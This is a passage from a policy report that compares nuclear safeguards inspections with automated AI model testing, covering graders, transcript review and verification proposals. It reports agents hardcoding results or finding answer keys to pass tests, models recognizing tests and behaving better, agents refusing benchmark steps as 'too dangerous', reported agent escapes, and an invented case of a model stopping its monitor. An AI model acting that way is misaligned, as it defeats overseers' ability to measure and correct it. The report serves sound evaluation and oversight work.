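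Libya's case suggests a way to respect both concerns. In March 2004 the Board found Libya, which had admitted to a secret weapons program, in non-compliance. It reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and praised Libya's cooperation. The Council welcomed Libya's decision to give up the program and imposed no sanctions over it. Goldschmidt wanted the Board to correct its decisions on South Korea and Egypt in the same way. The Board would then apply the same legal standard to every state and use its political judgment to decide what to ask of the Council.

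That works only if a finding has no automatic consequences. Goldschmidt also wanted the Council to rule in advance that any state found in non-compliance must suspend enrichment and similar work if it does not cooperate fully. Tying such penalties to a finding gives the Board more reason to avoid making one against a friendly state.

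## How AI agents test AI models today, and where people check them

The company that built an AI model runs many of the tests on it, and outside evaluators run others. Each decides for itself what the results mean, without a vote like the one the Board held on Iran. People choose the questions and interpret the answers, but other AI models now do much of the work in between.

Many of these tests involve agents, AI models that work toward a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each test produces a transcript, the full record of what the tested model and any agent testing it wrote and did. A grader (a program, another AI model or a person) then scores the tested model's answer or behavior.

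In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that it mostly reports average pass rates, which can hide important differences, and that its tests also generate thousands of transcripts. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for models that had cheated on tests, it found reading every transcript by hand infeasible, so it used AI reviewers to help.

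### One Petri audit from start to finish

Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in October 2025. It tests models for tendencies such as deception, cooperation with harmful requests, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the company released a third version in May 2026 and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

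An audit uses three models, called the auditor, the target and the judge. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, describes the process as follows.

1. People write a "seed", often a single paragraph describing what to test, or choose from more than 170 that come with the tool. One of these tests for sycophancy toward a user in a manic episode. People also choose the three models and the scoring dimensions.
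2. The auditor invents the user, writes the target's background instructions and talks to the target for up to 30 turns. It also makes up the results of any tools the target uses. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
3. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions. It justifies each score in writing and cites particular messages.
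4. The most concerning transcripts go to people for review.
5. People read them, decide what they mean and report the results.

Someone has to do the first step, but a team can skip the last two. Petri scores the transcripts before anyone opens them, so a team can average and publish the scores without reading any transcripts.

For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors, which produced 362 transcripts per target model. Three judges scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 sets of scores. At 15 minutes per transcript, a person would need about 90 hours, or more than two working weeks, to read all the transcripts for one model.

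People also decide how to turn scores into findings. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool to Petri, since integrated with it, that generates many scenarios around one behavior and measures how often the behavior occurs. In the published examples, the behavior counts as present if the judge scores it at least 7 out of 10. A threshold of 6 or 8 could give a different rate for the same transcripts.

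The choice of auditor can matter as much. Gupta and colleagues instructed some models to show an odd trait and compared them with the unmodified versions. For one trait, an increasingly peppy tone, the gap between the two versions was about six points with most auditors but only one point with GPT-5. Someone who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the model barely showed the trait.

### How evaluators build a grader and check it

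Inspect Scout, which UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs, runs automated graders over existing transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), written by a group that includes staff of AISI, CAISI and the evaluation organization METR, shows how to build such a grader, using a test of cybersecurity skills as an example.

Agents attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each and scored unexpectedly low. The researchers read some of the failed attempts and found that agents had refused important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) had scored these refusals as failures, although an agent that refuses a challenge might well be able to solve it.

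The researchers first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that used other words. They then gave an AI grader four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance of the task without an open refusal, and persistent refusal. The grader's labels matched a researcher's hand labels on 99.0 percent of 400 samples.

While reviewing these results, the researchers noticed that some agents had given up and called the challenge unsolvable. They added this behavior to the definition of avoidance and ran the grader again. An agreement rate measures only how well a grader applies the categories it was given, so a person had to read the results to find that one category was too narrow.

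Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading a sample of the transcripts that a grader did not flag, because otherwise nobody knows how much the grader misses. The IAEA has the same difficulty with the events that its image classifiers set aside.

### How often automated graders agree with people

Published agreement rates vary with the task. *Hippo* (2026) tested a judge that examines successful attempts by web agents and decides whether the agent really did the task or succeeded by luck. Two people who labeled the same 200 attempts agreed with each other on 195. The table compares this judge with the refusal grader and two of the judges Gupta and colleagues tried in Bloom.

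| What the grader had to decide | Human labels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four kinds of refusal an agent showed (Dubois and colleagues) | 400 samples, labeled by the researcher | 99.0% |
| Whether a web agent's success was genuine (*Hippo*) | 194 attempts on which two people agreed | 94.3% |
| How strongly a behavior was present, from 1 to 10 (Gupta and colleagues) | 40 transcripts | Rank correlation of 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

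An average can hide poor results in one area. The judge in *Hippo* agreed with people on every attempt at two of the websites, but on only 84.6 percent of attempts at a map site. Given the sample size, that means six of its 11 errors were on the map site.

The rank correlation is harder to interpret. It compares the order in which the judge and the people would put the transcripts. If d is the difference between a transcript's two ranks and n is the number of transcripts, then, leaving ties aside,

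correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

For 40 transcripts, a correlation of 0.86 means that the judge's rank for a transcript typically differs from the human readers' rank by about six places. The correlation ignores whether one set of scores is higher overall than the other. A judge that always scored two points below the readers would have a perfect correlation of 1, but with a threshold of 7 it would miss every transcript that the readers scored 7 or 8. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared low, medium and high scores separately, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people best on the low and high scores. They had adjusted their instructions to fix mistakes by the two Claude judges in the table, which probably helped those judges do well.

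When a behavior is rare, even an accurate grader raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a serious deception, and the grader correctly classifies 99 percent of the transcripts with deception and 99 percent of those without. It would flag about 110 transcripts, but only about 10 would be real cases. People could read all 110 in a few days, so the false alarms are manageable. If the grader flagged only 80 percent of the real cases, it would miss two, and people could find those only by reading unflagged transcripts as well.

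Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), six AI judges checked whether models had translated sentences correctly into formal logic, and two experts labeled 599 of the translations. The experts disagreed about three. After discussion, they accepted two of these as correct, rejecting a stricter reading that the AI judges had shared. A vote among the judges would have been wrong in both cases, though two cases are few.

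AI graders also sometimes favor their own output or that of similar models, according to Dubois and colleagues, which is a problem when a developer uses one of its models to judge another. Anthropic's audits for Petri 2.0 used judges from three companies, which should reduce the effect of any one model's preference for its own output. Using several judges would not remove a bias that all the judges shared, such as a preference for longer answers.

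### What people found in the records

Some of the best evidence for reading transcripts comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, in which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks. They had an AI tool search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts and other problems, then checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. In eight cases on a web research benchmark, the agent had found the answer key online. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

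Reading the records also exposed a fault in the testing software. One customer service agent's instructions included actual test tasks as examples. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after the runs were complete, and they discarded that agent's results.

Researchers have since found more problems with this benchmark, TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent has to help simulated customers who want to change flights while following the airline's policy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined transcripts from 13 agents, starting with tasks that almost no agent had solved. Two AI judges assessed whether each answer should have counted as correct, without seeing how the benchmark had scored it. The researchers then checked every task themselves and found errors in 25 of the 50.

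- In nine, the official solution conflicted with the airline's policy.
- In eight, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions.
- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

Without these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The excluded half must have averaged about 1.6 percent to bring the overall average down to 20.8, so agents had almost never solved those tasks reliably. The new figure describes the remaining tasks better, but it doesn't show that the agents would have solved the excluded ones if the errors had been fixed.

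In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found a different fault in HAL's results for the same benchmark. The software graded a conversation only after it had formally ended, such as when the agent handed the customer to a human colleague. HAL's general-purpose agent often quit after sending a last message, which did not count as a formal ending. The software therefore graded only 51 percent of this agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. It graded 98 percent of conversations for an agent written specifically for the benchmark.

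On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general-purpose agent appeared to be 13 percentage points worse. When Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions through the benchmark's own grading rule, its success rate rose from 30 to 43 percent, which closed the gap. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the rate rose only from 28 to 33 percent. Because Liu used the benchmark's own rule, any errors in the tasks still affect the corrected scores.

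Liu also found that the records themselves were unreliable. To grade an attempt, the software carried out the official solution in the same simulated airline, and HAL saved those steps as if the agent had taken them. This affected 68 percent of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record contained the complete official solution. Even a careful reader of these records could have reached the wrong conclusion about the agent.

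None of these faults produced an error message, and every wrong score looked plausible. Liu found them without running an agent, because HAL's records were public. HAL's maintainers reproduced the findings within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but as of 3 November 2026 they had not corrected the archived numbers.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. It asked for numerical answers that a program could check, because an AI judge could have introduced errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at first marked wrong on several problems it had solved. The researchers went back to the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the corrections, Astra had solved 49 of the 50. A review that starts with the answers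 marked wrong can find such errors, but it will miss any that the model and the expert both made, because those answers are marked correct.

### Models that recognize a test

Anthropic reported in its January 2026 account of Petri 2.0 that many capable models can recognize a test and adjust their behavior. A model may then appear safer in the test than it is in ordinary use. The clues can be small. Dubois and colleagues describe a benchmark of harmful requests where researchers discovered only later that error messages had shown the model a file path containing the word "benchmark".

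Anthropic tried two remedies. Its staff rewrote the seeds to make the scenarios more believable, and they added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a new version if it seems unrealistic. Together, these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent, equivalent to a drop from 40 transcripts in 100 to about 21. The classifier is off by default in the current version of Petri.

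Anthropic developed these remedies using cases in which the model wrote that it was being tested. It expected them to also reduce awareness that the model doesn't write down, but had no firm evidence of how much.

After the changes, several models scored lower for taking drastic action that nobody had requested, an apparent improvement. Anthropic's staff understood the result only after reading transcripts. The more realistic scenarios had probably hidden the opportunities for such action so well that some models never noticed them.

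Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* takes realism further by testing a coding agent inside the software that its customers use, with its real instructions and tools. Models still show signs of knowing when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more of these signs in Astra than in its predecessor.

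### Who receives the results, and who can demand a test

The developer usually sees the results first because it can test a model before anyone outside the company has access. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of them in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would see the tool's results as neutral and credible. The transfer makes the tool more independent, but a developer that runs Petri on its own model still chooses the seeds and the judge and decides what to publish.

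Outside evaluators produce their own results. UK AISI has evaluated leading AI systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It used an early version of Petri when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reports that Petri is now a major part of the institute's tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Academic groups can also recheck published transcripts, as Liu did with HAL's.

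Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

The Commission may soon use them. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews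 reports* (October 2026).

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate AI by early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

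- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

There is no international inspectorate for AI. National institutes do cooperate. For example, UK AISI announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. A government that wants to know how a foreign company's model behaves has to test the model itself, ask another country's institute, or rely on what the developer and outside researchers publish.

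## Which human checkpoints carry over to automated model testing

The nuclear cases contain nine human checkpoints between a device's record and a decision about a state. The table pairs each one with its closest equivalent in AI testing and gives this report's own verdict on whether it carries over. "Carries over" means the step would work with little change. "Changes form" means people still have to make the judgment, but with different evidence or under a different arrangement. "Fails" means nothing in AI testing currently does the same job.

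| Checkpoint | In nuclear safeguards | In AI testing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming that the record is authentic | An inspector checks signatures, serial numbers and seals | A reviewer checks that the transcript is complete and comes from the stated model and settings | Carries over |
| Choosing what the filter looks for | An inspector draws areas of interest | People write the scenarios and the grader's categories, then review what the testing agent did with them | Changes form |
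| Judging flagged items and sampling the rest | An inspector reviews flagged pictures and some of the others | Reviewers read flagged transcripts and a random sample of the others | Carries over |
| Comparing with the declaration | An inspector compares recorded movements with declared ones | Developers and governments have not agreed on a declaration | Fails |
| Putting an anomaly to the inspected party and re-measuring | The operator explains, and inspectors measure again | The developer explains, and evaluators rerun the test | Changes form |
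| Visiting unannounced | Inspectors arrive with little or no notice | Evaluators test the public product through ordinary accounts, and inspectors could visit data centers | Changes form |
| Weighing all evidence in a group | The state evaluation group proposes a conclusion | Evaluators, security specialists and people who know the developer do the same | Carries over |
| Reporting by an accountable head | The Director General reports to the Board | The head of a national institute or regulator reports under that country's rules | Changes form |
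| Deciding by a political body | The Board and the Security Council decide | No international body can, though the European Commission can act within the EU market | Fails |

Authentication carries over because a transcript is a digital file, which software can sign and number just as it signs a camera's pictures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) extends the idea to a whole data center. The inspecting side would record the time of all traffic in and out, along with a hash, a short code that changes if the data change. If a developer later had to account for how its computers were used, it would have to show that its declared work matched the stored hashes.

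Authentic records can still be wrong. In the airline benchmark, the testing software recorded steps that the agent had never taken, and signing the records would have preserved the error.

### The testing agent creates the evidence

A safeguards camera takes pictures on schedule regardless of what is in front of it, while a testing agent chooses what to write to the model, when to push harder and when to give up. The camera recorded the planted flask even though the standard filter would have skipped those pictures. If a testing agent never sets up a situation, there is no transcript of it to review.

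The number of tests can therefore exaggerate how much an agent has covered. Suppose it runs 2,000 tests, 20 on each of 100 scenarios, and finds no breach of a rule. If the tests were independent, evaluators could be 95 percent sure that the breach rate was below about 0.15 percent (3/2,000). But tests of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. If m is the number of tests per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results, the effective number of tests is

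2,000 / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With m = 20 and a correlation of 0.2, this gives about 417, and the limit rises to about 0.7 percent. Even this higher limit applies only to situations like the ones the agent tried.

Someone therefore has to approve the agent's scenarios beforehand and check afterwards what the agent did with them. The second check also requires a record of abandoned attempts. Otherwise, an agent that can go back and try a different approach may record only its most dramatic conversation, and a reader would not know that it took 15 attempts.

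*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to test a developer's models for compliance with a treaty. Fixed programs require their designers to anticipate a great deal. Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but they see the developer's secrets in the process. AI auditors can also adapt, and the inspectorate can wipe their memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues were unsure in 2025 when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to do this. Agents now run such tests routinely, so capability is less of an obstacle, but their reliability still needs checking.

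Secrecy could make it impossible for people to check flagged transcripts. Some chips have a security feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. For the strictest confidentiality, Baker and colleagues propose a compliance test that outputs only "yes" or "no". This would remove the human checkpoint, because reviewers would have no transcripts to judge.

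Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict. Under New START, a treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Baker (2023) cites this in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* as an example of the precautions states accepted. An equivalent for AI might let reviewers read the flagged transcripts in a sealed room without access to the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves.

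### No agreed unit of danger

The IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, but AI testing has no comparable number. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice directs developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks by default:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- humans losing control of a model
- harmful manipulation

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, consider the code important because companies had been assessing these risks without a common framework. Such a list shows developers what to test for, but not what result would be too dangerous.

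*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the difference to measurement. Arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. Research into the inner workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that experts would accept as conclusive.

Governments could still agree on a number, and it would not have to be exact, since the significant quantity is also only a planning figure. The harder problem is that a model's score depends on the tester's effort. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 percent for 10 attempts and 92 percent for 50. If the limit were 50 percent, the model would pass at a laboratory that made 10 attempts and fail at one that made 50. An agreement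 would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed as well as the score.

Without an agreed limit, an inspectorate also can't say how much testing is enough. To be 95 percent sure that breaches are rarer than one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 independent tests without a breach, and about 3 million to be equally sure that they are rarer than one in a million. Baker and colleagues recognize that a test score may not capture the harm a rule is meant to prevent. They suggest cautious thresholds where precise rules are impossible, which governments revise as they learn more.

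### Unannounced tests of a model that may notice them

Spent fuel emits the same radiation whether or not a detector is nearby, but a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual, much as a plant operator might during an expected inspection. The IAEA uses unannounced inspections to keep operators from preparing. An AI evaluator has to test without warning the developer and without the model recognizing the test.

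Once a model is on sale, evaluators can fairly easily test it without the developer knowing. A developer that knows about a test could supply a specially prepared version, so evaluators can buy access through ordinary accounts and compare the results with those from the supplied version. This doesn't work before release or for models that a company uses only internally.

Surprising a model is harder because the test itself often contains clues that it is a test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which models identified evaluations with up to 80 percent accuracy. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in them, but breaks a rule 1 percent of the time when it does not suspect a test. In 2,000 tests, it would break the rule about four times, a rate of 0.2 percent. In ordinary use, the rate would be 1 percent, five times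 as high. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.2 percent estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in ordinary use.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists outside testing as a way to notice unexplained gains in what models can do, but warns that evaluators lack techniques that stay reliable as models get better at recognizing tests. It also notes that outsiders cannot test a model they don't know exists.

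*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes periodic or surprise inspections of data centers as possible now, though they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that such access can often make up for verification technology that isn't ready yet. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also propose visits to developers, where inspectors would review code, check that the company carries out its model evaluations, and interview staff. They name the IAEA's inspections as the closest precedent. A developer could evade such a visit by hiding code or by finishing the work in an organization not registered as an AI developer.

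Inspectors at Fordow could compare the pipes with a declared design, but looking at a rack of chips reveals nothing about how the model on it behaves, so interviews with employees may be the most useful part of an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectorate controls. If all these appointments were the same length, the company could not tell who had reported something.

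States may resist this at first. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, governments would once have considered unannounced nuclear inspections an inadmissible violation of their sovereignty.

### Rerunning a test

Nobody can recreate the recording lost at Karaj, but evaluators can repeat an AI test if somebody has kept the exact model and settings.

An identical rerun should produce the same transcript word for word, which would confirm that the original is genuine. Getting an exact match takes care, and Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to it.

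- Models often choose among likely words at random. The developer has to record the starting values of the random number generator.
- Some models send each request through different internal parts depending on which other requests arrive at the same time. The inspectorate has to replay the whole batch.
- Computers round off decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Using whole numbers avoids this.

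They conclude that fairly simple methods make exact repetition feasible. Their analysis covers one model producing answers. An automated audit may also involve an auditor model, a judge model and changing web pages, and evaluators would have to preserve all of these to repeat the audit exactly.

Evaluators can also rerun a test with fresh randomness to estimate how often a behavior occurs. Three breaches in 100 runs would suggest a rate of 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. Each new run of the same model gives more evidence about the behavior that caused the alarm, whereas a nuclear inspector who remeasures a container learns what is in it now.

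All this depends on the developer keeping old versions and their records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a large model. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, since some companies promise certain customers that they will keep no data. An inspectorate could require developers to keep the model and the test records without asking them to store every customer's conversations.

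### What a developer would declare

Much of an inspector's reasoning about the spent fuel pond relied on the operator's declaration. AI developers publish system cards, but they have no common list of things they must declare.

Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal. Organizations that own or use thousands of specialized AI chips would declare the chips and what they used them for, including model weights, training data and code, through technology that keeps the contents confidential. Baker and colleagues build on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations and would have inspectors verify four things.

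- The declared computing work took place as described.
- The resulting models and data comply with the rules.
- Known data centers did no undeclared work.
- No hidden data centers exist.

A violator would choose whichever of these the inspectorate checks least well, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part.

Wasil and colleagues aim more narrowly to detect unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. Their ten methods range from satellite images to chips that report their own location. They leave for future research the question of how an international authority could verify that countries carry out required model evaluations.

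Both proposals mainly cover what the computers did. An inspector could use such a declaration to confirm which model produced a worrying transcript, but not to decide whether the developer had disclosed the behavior. For that, developers would also have to declare the failures they knew about, how often these occurred, and every test they had run, including those they left out of the system card. A failure missing from the list would then be an anomaly, like a flask missing from the operator's schedule. Developers could get around this by declaring so many possible failures that nothing counts as a surprise, so an agreement would need to require rates as well as descriptions.

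### An invented case: 2,000 tests and one suspected breach

In this invented case, several states have agreed that no AI model on sale may switch off the software that monitors it, and that each state is responsible for developers on its territory. An international inspectorate has an agent test one company's model 20 times in each of 100 scenarios, and a grader flags 40 of the 2,000 transcripts. In one, a simulated manager asks the model to free up disk space, and the model deletes the monitoring logs and stops the monitoring program.

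1. **The test manager confirms the record.** All 2,000 transcripts are present, their signatures are valid, and the hash of the tested model matches the one that the developer declared.
2. **Two reviewers read the flagged transcripts separately.** They agree that the grader misread 31, and that in eight the scenario had given permission to stop the monitoring. One remains. They also read 275 of the 1,960 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find no breach. They can then be 95 percent sure that fewer than about 20 of the 1,960 contain one. At 15 minutes per transcript, the reading takes each of them about two working weeks.
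3. **A lead inspector decides whether the test was fair.** The request to free up disk space might have sounded like permission. An exact rerun reproduces the transcript, and 100 fresh runs produce three breaches. The inspector adds an instruction that the monitoring must stay on, and another 100 runs produce two. Ambiguity alone therefore does not explain the behavior.
4. **The lead inspector asks the developer.** It answers that the public product has a safeguard, missing from the tested version, that blocks such commands. Inspectors can check this by running the scenario through ordinary customer accounts. If the safeguard stops every attempt, the question is whether the agreement forbids trying or only succeeding. If some attempts succeed, the explanation fails.
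5. **An evaluation group weighs everything.** It considers the tests, the developer's own records, staff interviews and reports from customers. At least one member had no part in designing the tests, and anyone who disagrees with the group's conclusion writes down why.
6. **The head of the inspectorate reports.** The report has to distinguish between a model that broke a rule, a developer that knew about it, and a government that failed to act.
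7. **The member states decide.** They hear the accused state and vote on whether it has breached the agreement.

People have read 315 of the 2,000 transcripts, and one has led to a charge against a state. Software could do most of the work in the first three steps, but a person has to be accountable for each decision. In the fifth step, the inspectorate might adopt the IAEA workshop's position that AI must not recommend the conclusion.

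The sixth step has no exact nuclear precedent, because a safeguards agreement makes the state itself responsible for nuclear material on its territory. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to detect. Failing to report one would be a sign of complicity, though a small country hosting a large foreign data center might honestly have missed the violation.

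If the evidence stays ambiguous, the proposed responses escalate. The inspectorate would first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its computers during the investigation. The members could also impose part of a penalty, so that a developer could not go unpunished through a series of doubtful cases. A shutdown would be very expensive for the developer, so it would be dangerous to let an inspectorate demand one based on step 2 alone. In this case, a shutdown would be hard to justify before step 4.

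Without such an agreement, the process today would usually end when the developer replied. The UK AI Security Institute cannot order a company to change a model or delay its release. Rost notes that if a company refuses to provide a model before release, no one has to tell Parliament or the public. In the EU, the Commission could take the case further.

### The arguments over an IAEA for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of the analyses also emphasize its limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is one of the more enthusiastic works, and counts the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for an enforceable AI agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also draws on other arms control treaties, including one that grants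 the right to demand a challenge inspection at a suspected chemical weapons site.

Baker is more cautious and limits his argument to rules on training AI with very large numbers of specialized chips. He did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. For each main problem in verifying such rules, he finds that nuclear arms control coped with one at least as difficult. His optimism depends on preparation, particularly on developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, though Baker acknowledges that violations could have stayed secret.

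Baker's history also shows how much the IAEA depends on outside help. He counts four states in which the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the 1991 war. An AI inspectorate would probably need such tips too, and would face the same suspicion of political bias that troubled states in the dispute over the state-level concept. It would also have fewer ways to check the tips because, as Baker notes, enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect, but AI development leaves no obvious equivalent.

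*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers three common objections to an IAEA for AI.

Governments do not agree on how dangerous advanced AI is. Independent evaluations can plausibly supply evidence about abilities a model shows openly, such as breaking into a computer. They are less reliable for behavior that a model may hide during tests, and evidence alone won't settle how much risk is acceptable.

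Another objection is that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. The reply is that training an advanced model takes expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, which inspectors can find. This is a good argument for monitoring data centers, but it doesn't help much once training is over, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them. Hatz reports that even supporters of chip controls see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights.

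The third objection is that the IAEA has failed. Those who disagree cite assessments that the agency has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for non-compliance. Iran offers evidence for both views. Inspectors discovered the change at Fordow within days, but they have not been able to enter the bombed sites since June 2025.

Rost argues, more fundamentally, that an IAEA for AI would copy the institution without the measurements that make it work. He rates the IAEA's accountability as strong because it rests on things that inspectors can measure without being as capable as those they inspect. AI evaluations can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. His ratings are one analyst's judgment, and he accepts that he cannot use his six cases to separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions.

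The contrast is real but somewhat overstated, because the IAEA can't prove an absence either. Its broader conclusion is only as strong as its chance of detecting undeclared material. But inspectors can estimate their chance of detection better than model evaluators can. Inspectors can calculate the chance that a random check of a pond includes one of two dummy fuel assemblies, because the dummies can't affect which assemblies are checked. When a model may recognize a test, evaluators don't know the chance of detection, and it may fall as models improve.

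Politics is the most immediate obstacle. The United Nations agreed in 2025 to set up a 40-member scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but neither conducts inspections. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States rejected the dialogue that September, arguing that centralized control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. Even a body with broad support might reach uneven decisions, as the IAEA's Board did over South Korea and Iran.

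Baker would start with a limited system that governments could strengthen later. IAEA safeguards grew this way, at first covering only research and experimental reactors. But they took roughly three decades to include the search for undeclared facilities, and a common criticism in Hatz's review is that AI develops faster than institutions can respond.
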